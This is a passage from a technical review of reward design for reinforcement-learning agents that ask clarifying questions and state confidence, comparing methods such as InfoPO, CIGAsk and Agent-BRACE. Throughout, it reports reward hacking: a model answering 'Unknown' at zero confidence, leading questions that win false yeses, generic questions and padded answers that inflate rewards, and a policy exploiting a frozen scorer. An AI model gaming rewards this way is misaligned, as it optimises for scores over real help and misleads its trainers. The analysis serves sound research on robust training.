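A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster can't change the outcome. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this condition fails for models that answer a question and state how confident they are that the answer is right. The reward depends on that confidence and on whether the answer is correct, but the model also chooses the answer. A model that can't be sure of being right can therefore always achieve perfect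 calibration by giving a useless answer and reporting zero confidence.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did this when its only reward was a logarithmic score or the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the stated confidence. On easy problems from BigMath, a mathematics dataset, its accuracy was about 0.01% with the logarithmic score, compared with 95.4% when it was rewarded only for correctness. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

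Adding a point for a correct answer isn't always enough. With natural logarithms, a model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, while a deliberate failure earns zero. So the model does best by attempting the questions it finds easy and throwing away the rest. With a point for correctness and a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5. Accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed fits this account:

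| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and ordinary Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they derive conditions that prevent it from increasing the reward. The score must be proper, and a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one, even at the lowest confidence. The ordinary Brier version meets both conditions. If a model reports its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so greater accuracy always raises the expected reward. The logarithmic version fails because a right answer given with almost no confidence receives a large penalty. It becomes safe if the designer gives the score a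 smaller weight and keeps stated confidence away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues also trained without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so large penalties kept their full size.

An agent can't use this trick in the same form against IGPO and ΔBelief-RL, because the gold answer is fixed before the conversation starts and the agent can't make it easier to predict. The trick would become possible if a designer scored the accuracy of the agent's confidence in its own final action. An agent torn between Lee and Ortiz could then score well by sending the report to nobody and truthfully stating that it had no confidence this was right. Real users are a harder case, because a leading question can create the preference that the agent is scored on predicting, and no scoring rule will penalize this.

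### Where a gold answer is hard to come by

All of these rewards need a gold answer for every training conversation. Gold answers are easy to get with simulated users but much harder to get for logs of real conversations, where nobody may have recorded what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues say the need for gold answers is the main limit on using IGPO for open-ended tasks.

The gold answer also has to be right, and mistakes in it do more damage when it is used to score every turn than when it is used to score only the last. IGPO did worse than outcome-only training on about 3.6% of test questions. Among these, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found ambiguous questions that left out a condition. A clarifying agent could ask the user for the missing condition, but this helps only if the simulated user's answer matches the condition that the gold answer assumes.

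Rewards tied to the true answer work poorly for tasks with several good answers. Suppose a user would be equally happy with a recipe for mushroom risotto or lentil curry, but the training data list only the risotto. A question that leads the agent to the curry loses points because it lowers the probability of the risotto, even though it helped the user. The ΔBelief-RL paper acknowledges that training against a single reference answer may narrow what an agent produces.

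Liang and colleagues average the log-probability over several accepted answers. This is fairer than picking one, but it rewards an agent for spreading its probability evenly across them. An agent that puts 98% on the risotto and 1% on the curry averages −3.3 bits, while one that puts 49.5% on each averages −1.0, although both are 99% sure of an acceptable dinner. Adding the two probabilities before taking the logarithm would score them equally.

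*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards questions without using the policy's probabilities. It breaks a reference answer into units and rewards each question for the number of units it brings out, up to a cap that stops one lucky question from dominating the comparison. A second term estimates how well the conversation is likely to end from that point. A question that brings out nothing scores below the average for its place in the conversation. An agent can't raise the unit count by becoming more confident, and a partly useful question gets partial credit. The method takes more preparation because someone has to write a complete reference answer and decide what counts as a unit.

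## Comparing with a masked reply

A reward based on the gold answer can credit an agent for something it already knew, as when the wording of "You mean the quarterly report, to Lee?" raises its belief in A before the user replies. To remove that credit, the trainer can score the conversation twice, once with the user's real reply and once with a masked reply, a placeholder such as "No information found." in the same position, and subtract one score from the other. Both versions contain the question, so the effect of its wording on the belief cancels out.

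Suppose the agent starts with 25% on each of the four meanings, asks that question, hears "yes" and ends up certain of A. An ordinary entropy reward gives it 2 bits however it got there. The masked reward depends on what the agent would have believed with the placeholder:

| | Belief in A with the placeholder | Belief in A with the real "yes" | Ordinary reward (bits) | Masked reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
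| The wording convinces the agent | 97% | 100% | 2 | 0.24 |
| The "yes" convinces the agent | 25% | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The comparison also removes the reward for self-completion, where the agent answers its own question, because the invented answer stands in both versions.

The 2-bit reward in the bottom row is fair if the user is truthful. But a yes from the agreeable user described earlier justifies only 29% confidence in A, and the masked reward is still 2 bits. The reward measures how much the reply changed the agent's belief, so an agent that believes both kinds of yes gets the same reward for an unreliable one as for a reliable one.

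Scoring the gold answer with both the real reply and the placeholder would help. If a false yes is taken as true, the right meaning becomes less likely than it is with the placeholder, which lowers the reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* does this, using a frozen model to do the scoring. InfoPO, the masked method with the most detailed tests for gaming, doesn't use the gold answer in its information reward.

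### Holding the next action fixed

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what the agent does next instead of what it believes. Suppose the agent asks which report the user means, the user replies "the quarterly one", and the agent opens the quarterly report. Once the conversation is over, the trainer computes the probability that the policy assigns to the exact words of that last action, given everything that came before. It then replaces the user's reply with "No information found." and computes the probability of the same words again. If the probability is 96% with the reply and 48% with the placeholder, the reply has doubled it, so the trainer credits the agent's question with 1 bit.

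In general, if the next action consists of L tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward for the question is

(1/L) Σₖ [log π(yₖ | h, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yₖ | h, ∅, earlier tokens)]

Here π is the policy's probability, h is the conversation up to and including the question, o is the user's reply and ∅ is the placeholder. Both terms use the same action, so chance differences between two freshly written actions can't affect the score. The method needs no extra conversations with the simulated user, but the additional scoring made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

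Because the formula divides by L, a reply that changes one word of a 20-word action earns a twentieth of what it would earn if the action were that one word. The reward also counts only the reply's effect on the next action. An agent that asks which Sam the user means, and then asks which report, may earn almost nothing for the question about Sam, because it would have asked much the same question about the report without the answer.

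*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) handles delayed effects by deleting one search turn at a time from a finished conversation and measuring how much less likely the gold answer becomes. Later turns stay in place, so an early search gets credit for evidence that became useful only at the end. But *LOTAPO* deletes the agent's query along with the result, so the measurement includes the effect of the query's own wording, which masking only the result would cancel out. For an agent that questions users, this would again reward leading questions such as "You mean the quarterly report, to Lee?"

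### What the reward measures on average

Kong and colleagues prove two theorems about their reward. The first is that the average reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action, given the conversation so far. On average, then, the reward measures how much someone could learn about the reply by watching what the agent does next.

This is different from how much the reply reveals about what the user wants. If the agent asks for the user's favourite colour and mentions it in its next message, the question earns a reward because the reply influenced the action, even though the colour has nothing to do with the report. Copying from the reply is often useful, though, as when an agent asks for an order number and puts it into its next database lookup.

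The second theorem gives the minimum information an agent needs to succeed. If there are M equally likely intents and the agent identifies the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward must on average be at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before. With the four meanings of the Sam request, an agent that is always right needs 2 bits and one that is right 90% of the time needs 1.37. An agent that guesses is right 25% of the time and needs none.

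Under the theorem, information is necessary for success but not sufficient. Suppose an agent always sends the report to Ortiz when the reply is "Lee" and to Lee when the reply is "Ortiz". Its action depends completely on the reply, so it earns the full reward even though it fails every time.

Kong and colleagues' experiments agree. They trained two small Qwen models on three sets of tasks: UserGym, which includes travel planning and guessing games, ColBench, where the agent writes code with a user, and τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench in which the user can sometimes act too. They also trained versions on the information reward alone. These are averages over 13 scores, most of them success rates:

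| | Untrained | Information reward only | Best rival training method | Full InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.267 | 0.312 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.326 | 0.319 | 0.416 | 0.481 |

Qwen3-4B did slightly worse when trained with the information reward alone than with no training. The full method, which also rewards success, outperformed the other methods on average for both models, although its lead on τ²-Bench was only about a percentage point.

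### The fixed placeholder

The first theorem describes a slightly different reward from the one in the experiments. In the theorem, the probability without the reply is an average. One takes every reply the user might have given, works out what the agent would do after each, and weights the results by how likely each reply was. The implementation inserts "No information found." instead. (The theorem also leaves out the division by L.)

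A standard result shows what the substitution does. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, work out what happens to the formula for mutual information when some other distribution stands in for the true average. Applied to InfoPO, and ignoring the division by L, it gives

average reward = I(reply; next action) + D(average behaviour ‖ behaviour after the placeholder)

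where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This extra term is positive unless the agent behaves after "No information found." exactly as it does on average after real replies. The reward is therefore at least as large as the mutual information and can be much larger.

The extra payment matters most with agreeable users. Suppose the agent believes every yes and acts on it at once, picks at random among B, C and D after a no, and would pick at random among all four meanings after the placeholder. These are the average rewards in bits:

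| Question and user | Information about the meaning | Reward, averaging over possible replies | Reward with a fixed placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which report?", truthful user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "You mean A, right?", user accepts 80% of wrong suggestions | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| "You mean A, right?", user always says yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The useful question gets the highest reward if the trainer averages over possible replies, but the lowest if it uses the fixed placeholder. The difference is clearest with a user who always says yes. The agent could have predicted that reply, so the mutual information is zero, and the entire 2-bit reward comes from comparing "yes" with a message that no user would have sent. Even averaging gives too high a reward for the 80% user, because it also treats the agent's reaction as correct.

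These figures are calculated, and they assume that the leading wording leaves the agent undecided until the user replies. If the wording alone persuaded the agent, it would also be confident with the reply masked, and the reward would be almost zero, as in the 97% example. So the masked reward discourages questions that convince the agent by themselves, but not questions that the user readily answers yes to.

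To check whether the choice of placeholder matters, Kong and colleagues compared their string with "Empty observation.", random tokens and a repeated padding token. The average reward ranged from 0.193 to 0.220, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the exact wording is unimportant. But all four placeholders stand for the absence of a reply, and none approximates the replies a user might have given, so the test does not resolve the gap between the theorem and the implementation. They also compared only the size of the reward, not agents trained with each placeholder.

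Liang and colleagues did train agents with different comparison texts, and the choice mattered for their search agents. Comparing the retrieved documents with random ones from other questions gave an average accuracy of 43.0%. Comparing them with an empty context gave 40.3%, the same as using no information reward. They attribute the gap to length, since a long document affects a model differently from an empty context, whatever the document contains. Users' replies are usually much shorter than documents, which may be why the choice of placeholder mattered less in InfoPO.

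Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, use the same next-action comparison as InfoPO, but they leave the retrieved text in place and block the model's attention to it while it scores the next action. This keeps the length and position of everything the same. They target agents that have already made up their minds and search only for confirmation. Such an agent's next step would be equally likely without the evidence, so the search earns almost nothing, and they report that training reduced this habit. But blocking attention doesn't solve the problem of the believed yes. They show that the average of their score, before dividing by length, is the divergence between behaviour with and without the evidence. This divergence can be large even when the evidence was entirely predictable.

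Two other approaches would come closer to the average in the theorem. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* describes the first, which estimates the average from the other examples in a batch. In the second, the trainer could put a questioning agent's question to simulated users with different intents and use their replies in place of the placeholder. If they all said yes, the reward would be zero. This would need several more simulated replies per question, and the simulated users would have to be people who could plausibly have sent the same request.

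The other approach is to train a model for the comparison. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much an input helps a model predict the right label. It fine-tunes a separate model to predict without the input, so that model learns the average over inputs. InfoPO doesn't train its policy this way on "No information found.", so there is no particular reason its behaviour after that string should match its average behaviour.

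### Generic questions and the gate

Questions such as "Could you tell me more?" can also earn this reward, much as vague questions did in Deng and colleagues' training. A long reply gives the agent a lot to respond to, so its next action can depend heavily on the reply even if the question was poorly thought out.

InfoPO's main protection is what Kong and colleagues call a variance gate. It reduces the weight of the information reward when some attempts at a task do better than others, since the outcomes can then guide learning by themselves. Each choice's score is the outcome score plus β × g × the information score, both rescaled within the GRPO group, with

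g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

β is the chosen weight, s is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and T sets how sharply the gate closes. If every attempt gets the same outcome, s is zero and g is 0.5, its highest value. At the start of training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all five attempts had the same outcome in 31% of the groups on ColBench and 76% on τ²-Bench.

To see what the gate does, Kong and colleagues sorted questions on τ²-Bench into two kinds. A targeted question asks for at least one item from a predefined list of useful details, such as a phone number or an order number. A generic question is a broad opener that names no missing detail. They then looked at the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards:

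| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-reward turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-reward turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned higher rewards on average than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. Response length also correlated more strongly with reward (0.35 without the gate, 0.16 with it). When Kong and colleagues compared targeted and generic questions whose responses were similar in length, the targeted ones earned 0.319 more with the gate and 0.055 less without it.

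This is one of the few direct observations of an information reward drawing a questioning agent towards a shortcut, and it happened even though the reward already used a masked reply. That makes sense because the masked reply omits the user's long answer, so the comparison doesn't cancel that answer's effect. Part of the improvement may come from giving the information reward less weight, since the version without the gate used a fixed weight, while the gate never lets through more than half of β.

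The gate also works very differently across sets of tasks. On τ²-Bench, T was 0.05. If one attempt in five succeeds, s is 0.4 and g falls from 0.5 to about 0.0003, which switches the information reward off. On UserGym, T was 0.5, and the same outcomes only lower g to 0.31. For outcome rewards between 0 and 1, the gate on UserGym can't reduce the information reward to much less than half its peak weight. The good results from the τ²-Bench diagnostics may therefore not carry over to tasks with a softer gate.

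The gate also doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the information reward alone then determines which questions the update favours. This lets the agent learn from a good question in a failed conversation, as intended, but if one attempt earned its reward with a false yes, nothing in the group offsets that reward.

The overall weight, β, still has to be small. InfoPO performed well with β between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the agent seeking feedback instead of finishing the task. At 2.0, even with a working gate, the information score would still count for 0.62 times as much as the outcome score, given UserGym's setting and one success in five.

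### A matching test for leading questions

Kong and colleagues tested for generic questions but not leading ones, and their categories probably wouldn't separate leading questions from targeted ones. "Your order number is 4471, isn't it?" could count as targeted because it concerns a detail on the list. In a separate check, they found that good actions earned an average information reward of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. But they counted a message to the user as good if it wasn't empty or repetitive, so a leading question would count as good.

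The agents trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user. When GPT-4.1 replaced it in testing, average scores stayed about the same on UserGym and rose on ColBench and τ²-Bench. This gives some indirect reassurance, because an agent that depended on some peculiarity of GPT-4o-mini would probably have done worse. But if both models accept wrong suggestions equally often, the swap wouldn't reveal whether the agents exploit that.

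A matching test would pause conversations at the same point and ask the same question in neutral and leading words, including cases where the suggestion contradicts the user's hidden intent. It would record the false-yes rate and information reward for each version. Suppose the suggestion is wrong, the user accepts it 80% of the time in leading words and 10% of the time in neutral words, and the agent believes every yes. With the fixed placeholder and the same assumptions as the table of questions and users, the leading version would earn 1.68 bits on average and the neutral one 0.57 bits. A gap like that would show that leading wording earns more reward even when it takes the agent further from what the user wants.

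The test should report the two probabilities behind each reward and their difference. If a leading question also raises the probability of the next action in the masked version, the agent's own question is causing the increase, and the comparison cancels it as intended. If the probability rises only after the user wrongly answers yes, the comparison does not cancel the increase. Repeating the measurement during training, with and without the gate, would show whether the agent learns to ask more leading questions.

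## Letting a frozen or separate model measure the belief

Gold answers and masked replies limit what an agent can gain from a distorted belief, but most of these rewards still use the current policy's probabilities. With a frozen reference, the trainer instead copies the model, keeps the copy fixed during training, and computes the reward from the copy's probabilities.

Suppose training has made the policy jump to 97% on meaning A whenever someone asks it to send the report to Sam. A frozen copy that reads the same conversation still puts 25% on each of the four meanings, so the jump adds no reward. The policy can now change its score only through the questions it writes and the replies they get.

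### CIGAsk's reward, step by step

CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combines a frozen scorer with a gold answer and a masked reply. Its main test set is PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and texts. In one example, the user asks for the operating loss carryforward amount, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The agent asks which period the user means, and the user says December 31, 2019. The frozen model then computes the log-probability of the gold answer, 73,260, once with this reply in the conversation and once without it:

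IG = log P(gold answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(gold answer | conversation without it)

CIGAsk measures the change in the gold answer's log probability in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It clips the change to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3, so each question scores between −0.15 and 0.6 points. If a reply doubles the probability of the gold answer, the gain is 0.69 nats and the question earns 0.21 points. The final answer earns up to 1 point for its word overlap with the gold answer.

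An information reward gives an agent no reason to start asking if it never asks, and the model that CIGAsk starts from asked no questions at all on PACIFIC. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus that depends on the dataset's labels for ambiguous requests:

| | Agent asks | Agent answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Correctly answering a clear request without asking earns no bonus, so the agent can't collect points just by staying silent.

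For each request, CIGAsk samples five attempts and makes two comparisons. It compares the attempts' final rewards, including the bonus, as GRPO normally does. It also compares each question's information gain with those of the other questions in the group, and applies the result only to the question itself. In this second comparison, if only one question has a nonzero gain, it is compared only with itself and gets no credit for information, however good it was. If every question made the gold answer less likely, the least harmful one still gets a positive score. The weight of 0.3 also has little effect in this comparison, because CIGAsk divides the gains by their spread.

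Clipping weakens the gold answer's protection against a false yes. The user who accepts 80% of wrong suggestions will often say yes to "You mean A, right?" when A is wrong. If each yes moves the frozen scorer from 25% to 97% on A, the question loses about 1.5 nats on average without clipping. With clipping, a false yes loses only 0.5 nats, and the question gains about 0.08 nats on average. Asking which report the user means still gains far more, at 0.69 nats. These figures are calculated, and nobody has tested this in training.

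### The frozen scorer against the current policy

To find out whether freezing matters, CIGAsk's designers trained a second 7-billion-parameter model with the current policy as the scorer and everything else unchanged. They also trained one with no information reward, which kept the bonus and the reward for the final answer. On PACIFIC's 1,952 test questions, the three models did as follows:

| Scorer | F1, all questions | F1 after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
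|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | .795 | .768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Current policy | .607 | .359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information reward | .744 | .700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

The self-scored model did much worse than the one with a frozen scorer. It also did worse than the one with no information reward, so letting the policy score itself hurt performance. Its overall F1 was only slightly above the .581 of the supervised model that never asks questions.

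All of these results come from a single random seed. Setting the bonus to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3 lowered F1 to about .70, which gives a rough idea of how much a small change can matter. The gap between the frozen and self-scored models is twice as large as that drop, so it probably isn't just noise, but repeated runs are needed to confirm that.

It is harder to say why the self-scored model did worse. If it had learned to exploit its own scoring, its reward should have climbed while its answers got worse. But its average reward rose only from .47 over the first 100 updates to .53 over the last 100, while the average for the model with a frozen scorer rose from .62 to .78. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* argues that the score became a less consistent guide because it drifted as the policy changed. That is plausible, but the gap in reward already existed in the first 100 updates,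 when the two scorers should have been most alike.

The low reward doesn't rule out belief collapse either. Belief collapse raises an entropy reward, but it can lower CIGAsk's. A model that is already certain of one meaning hardly changes its probabilities when the user replies, so its questions stop earning reward. This would fit the model's asking about fewer than a quarter of the ambiguous requests. But a model that had become better at guessing the answer from the table would also gain less from asking. The paper reports neither the model's calibration nor the two probabilities behind each reward, so there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

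### Agents that learned well from their own scores

Self-scoring doesn't always fail. IGPO and ΔBelief-RL both use the current policy's probability of the gold answer, and both beat training on outcomes alone. InfoPO also uses the current policy's probabilities, but of the agent's next action, not the gold answer.

ΔBelief-RL even did worse when it measured belief with a lagged copy of the policy, whose weights follow the policy's with a delay. Its designers tried this because other researchers had used a lagged copy to keep a model from over-optimising its reward. But the lagged version in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* also left out the clipping that made the best version stable, so a lagged scorer with clipping might have done well.

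A lagged copy also has to supply both probabilities, the one before the user's answer and the one after it. Suppose the current policy assigns a probability of 50% to the right meaning and the older copy assigns it 25%. If the reward subtracts the copy's log-probability from the policy's, the agent earns 1 bit before the user has told it anything.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some support for using a separate model as the scorer. DeepSeek-V3.2 played 20 Questions, and two small Qwen3 models assigned a probability to the secret word as they read the games. That probability rose over the course of the games, and it rose more in the games that DeepSeek won. So a model can measure progress in a conversation that another model conducted, although this experiment used the scores only to analyse finished games, not to train a model.

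### When a policy exploits a fixed scorer

Zhao and colleagues found the clearest case of a policy exploiting a frozen scorer when they trained on maths problems with Intuitor's self-certainty reward. They compared a fixed copy of the starting model with a scorer that updated along with the policy. Both runs used 224 responses per update, a quarter of the number in their main runs. Around the 100th update, the policy with the fixed scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run with the updating scorer stayed stable.

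The trick raises the average by adding easy tokens, like the repetitive padding that other confidence rewards produced. Easy tokens should also raise the average when the scorer is updated, so it isn't obvious why updating prevented the trick. Zhao and colleagues say only that the reward changed along with the policy.

Updating the scorer didn't reliably prevent similar behaviour in larger models. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem it had been given and went straight on to an unrelated one. It did this before any training, and training made the behaviour worse. Results were stable with a simpler prompt, a much lower learning rate and 16 responses per problem instead of 7. The stable run with the smaller model therefore shows that an updating scorer can work where a fixed one fails, but not that updating works in general.

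CIGAsk's frozen scorer is harder to exploit in this way because it measures the probability of a gold answer that the policy didn't write, whereas Intuitor's scorer measures the certainty of text written entirely by the policy. CIGAsk also subtracts the same measurement taken without the user's reply, so a solved problem added to the question would appear in both versions and its effect would mostly cancel out.

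But the policy could still learn to write questions that mislead the frozen scorer until the user replies. Suppose the four meanings are equally likely and the agent asks a truthful user, "It's the annual report, right?" Without the reply, the wording might lead the scorer to put 45% on each annual meaning and 5% on each quarterly one. With the reply, the scorer correctly puts 50% on each of the two remaining meanings.

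- If the user wants the quarterly report, the right meaning goes from 5% to 50%, a gain of 3.32 bits.
- If the user wants the annual report, it goes from 45% to 50%, a gain of 0.15 bits.

The average is 1.74 bits, while "Which report?" earns 1 bit for the same information. The extra 0.74 bits rewards correcting a mistake that the question caused. CIGAsk's cap of 2 nats (2.89 bits) lowers the average to 1.52 bits, which is still more than the neutral question earns. A self-scoring policy could earn the extra reward too, but it might become harder to sway as it trains. A frozen model can't become harder to sway, so once the policy finds wording that works, that wording will keep working. This result also comes from arithmetic, and the CIGAsk paper doesn't report any such questions.

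### What the agent itself doesn't know

The best argument for letting the policy measure its own belief is that a question is useful only if the agent doesn't already know the answer. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* points out that the same question can be useful to one agent but not to another. Deng and colleagues chose the policy's own model as the scorer for a similar reason, though they accept that any sufficiently capable language model could be the scorer.

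A frozen copy starts with the same knowledge as the policy, but their knowledge diverges during training. Suppose the policy has learned that people at one company mean the quarterly report when they say "the usual one", and is rightly 97% sure of it. Asking which report they want would gain it only 0.19 bits on average. A frozen copy that never learned the phrase might start at 50% and credit the question with a full bit, which encourages the policy to ask an unnecessary question. The frozen copy can also give too little credit. If the user answers the question with "the usual one", the policy learns what it needs, but the frozen copy can't interpret the reply and gives the question no credit.

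To limit unnecessary questions, CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 points when the agent asks about a request labeled as clear. But the label records whether people found the request ambiguous, which may not match what the policy has learned since. CIGAsk also trained the policy for at most 300 updates and penalized it for moving away from the reference model, so the policy had limited opportunity to learn things its scorer hadn't. Its results therefore don't show how well a frozen copy would work over a much longer run.

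An agent may also lack knowledge about the world rather than about the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) builds on Deng and colleagues' reward to train one model both to question the user and to check facts with a verifier. The model is rewarded for questions that make the user's goal more probable and for checks that make the correct next action more probable. In both cases, the scorer must lack roughly the same knowledge as the agent, or it will reward the wrong queries.

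Training curves are harder to interpret when the model being trained also measures the belief. In Deng and colleagues' training, the log-probability of the user's goal before the question fluctuated without a clear trend, while the log-probability after the reply rose further and further above it. They take this as a sign that the policy was getting more useful information from users, and it is evidence against the idea that the policy simply became more confident in every context. But their scorer was also changing, and it might have learned to react more strongly to any reply. CIGAsk's information gain also grew during training, but its scorer was frozen and couldn't learn to do this. That growth must have come from the questions and the replies they got, either because the questions improved or because the wording exploited the scorer.

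### A separately trained belief model

A third model could keep learning without sharing the policy's reward. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design with agents that play text adventure games. One model tracks the game by listing claims, such as where a key is, and giving each a label from "confirmed" to "unknown". The policy reads this list, the goal and the latest observation, then chooses an action. It earns 1 point for winning and nothing for a narrower belief, so its reward doesn't directly encourage it to push the belief model towards certainty.

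The belief model has its own rewards for including new observations, making claims that match the true state of the game, using the full range of labels, and helping the policy succeed. A larger language model, with 30 billion parameters, judges the first two. The label reward is highest when the claims are spread evenly over the seven labels, so it works in the opposite direction to a reward for reducing entropy. This should discourage collapse, but it also penalises an accurate list of facts that the agent has good reason to call "confirmed".

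The reward for correct claims isn't a proper scoring rule. A true claim with the wrong level of certainty gets half credit, and a false claim gets none. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and the judge, who can see that it is true, treats "probable" as too cautious. Then "probable" gets 0.35 points on average and "confirmed" gets 0.7. Overconfidence would score higher, and the reward for varied labels would have to offset that advantage.

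The belief model was too cautious. In the first few steps of a game, 68% of the claims it labelled "unknown" were true, while claims it labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time. Its Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving a probability of 50%, although Singh and colleagues describe it as well below chance level. The score is poor partly because they count "unknown" as a probability of zero. Claims that are true 68% of the time then score 0.68 on average, whereas counting "unknown" as 50% would give 0.25. The same 30-billion-parameter model judged the claims in training and in this test, so any consistent mistakes would affect both.

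Singh and colleagues also tried freezing the belief model and training only the policy. Average success across three kinds of game fell from 72.8% to 51.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 79.3% to 56.7% for Qwen3-4B. This large drop isn't direct evidence against CIGAsk's design, because the policy in *Agent-BRACE* doesn't receive the full history of the game and needs the belief model in order to act. In CIGAsk, the policy receives the whole conversation, and the frozen copy only calculates the reward. Still, the result suggests that a belief estimator not trained on the task can miss a lot of important information.

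For clarification, developers could train a separate model with a proper scoring rule to predict the user's hidden intent from conversations, then use its probabilities to reward the policy's questions. If those conversations included false yeses, the model could learn how reliable a yes is. None of these experiments tried this, and it would require gold answers and training a second model. *Agent-BRACE* needed the true state of each game and four A100 GPUs, even with policies of only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

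### Calculating the belief with Bayes' rule

The trainer could also calculate the updated belief instead of asking a model for it. This requires a list of possible intents, a starting probability for each, and the chance of each reply under each intent. For the user who accepts 80% of wrong suggestions, the calculation correctly raises the probability of A from 25% to 29% after a yes. This option deals with an agreeable user most directly, provided that someone has measured how often the user says yes to a wrong suggestion.

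*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an explicit list of this kind to decide whether to ask or act. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate how good each action would be under each possible intent, then averages each action's estimates, weighted by the current probabilities of the intents. It samples several questions and chooses the one expected to improve the next action most, after subtracting a penalty for asking.

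Suppose sending the right report to the right Sam earns 1 point and asking a question deducts 0.1. If the agent acts immediately, its expected score is 0.25. Asking which report the user means raises its chance of success to 50%, for an expected score of 0.4 after the deduction. Asking the agreeable user "You mean A, right?" raises that chance only to 30%, for an expected score of 0.2, which is worse than acting without asking. An agent that values questions this way gains nothing from certainty that doesn't improve its actions, though its estimates still depend on the language model that scores them.

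The calculation depends on an accurate list and accurate reply probabilities, so it still fails the user who wants both reports sent to Lee. No one can write down every possible intent behind a travel request, so a language model has to propose the candidates and estimate how the user would reply under each. If that model is the current policy, it can still game the reward to some extent by changing those estimates.

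The table compares the five options with nothing else added to the reward. Adding a gold answer or a masked reply would close some of the gaps.

| Who measures the belief | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Credit for questions whose answers the policy already knows, if its belief is accurate | Belief collapse, drifting scores, belief in an agreeable yes | Extra scoring, but no extra model |
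| Slowly updated copy | Quick gains from a sudden change in the policy's belief | Gradual overconfidence that the copy picks up later, belief in an agreeable yes | A second copy and a choice of update speed |
| Frozen copy | Any gain from changing how the policy reports its belief | Exploitation of the scorer's fixed errors, outdated knowledge, belief in an agreeable yes | A second copy, which GRPO often keeps anyway for its penalty on moving away from the starting model |
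| Separately trained belief model | Direct influence of the policy's own overconfidence | Flaws in the belief model's reward or judge, belief in an agreeable yes unless it trains on false ones | A second model to train and access to the truth |
| Explicit Bayesian update | Updates that the evidence doesn't justify, including after an agreeable yes if the false-yes rate is known | Missing candidates, wrong reply probabilities | A list of candidates and reply probabilities for every question |

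For larger training runs, Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the frozen copy periodically. This looks like a sensible compromise between a frozen copy and the current policy, but the right update speed is hard to choose. Their policy found a weakness in a fixed scorer after only about 100 policy updates, so the copy would have to change faster than that to remove the weakness in time. But each time the copy is updated, it also picks up any overconfidence the policy has developed since the last update, and that overconfidence then affects how it scores conversations.

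## Tests that separate gaming from real learning

An agent's information reward can rise for at least four reasons, and the reward curve alone can't distinguish them. The agent may be asking better questions or understanding the replies better, which is what the training is for. It may also be growing overconfident, or finding wording that gets an easy yes.

Falling entropy within a conversation is just as ambiguous. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that updates an explicit belief as it asks questions. On a set of medical cases, the average entropy of that belief fell from about 1.4 to 0.82 nats over the course of questioning, and the probability of its top answer rose from about 35% to 66%. The paper points out that a more concentrated belief is not necessarily correct.

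Better tests need saved copies of the policy from several points in training and a set of requests whose true meaning the researcher knows. Most of these tests need no further training.

### Confidence, accuracy and a second scorer

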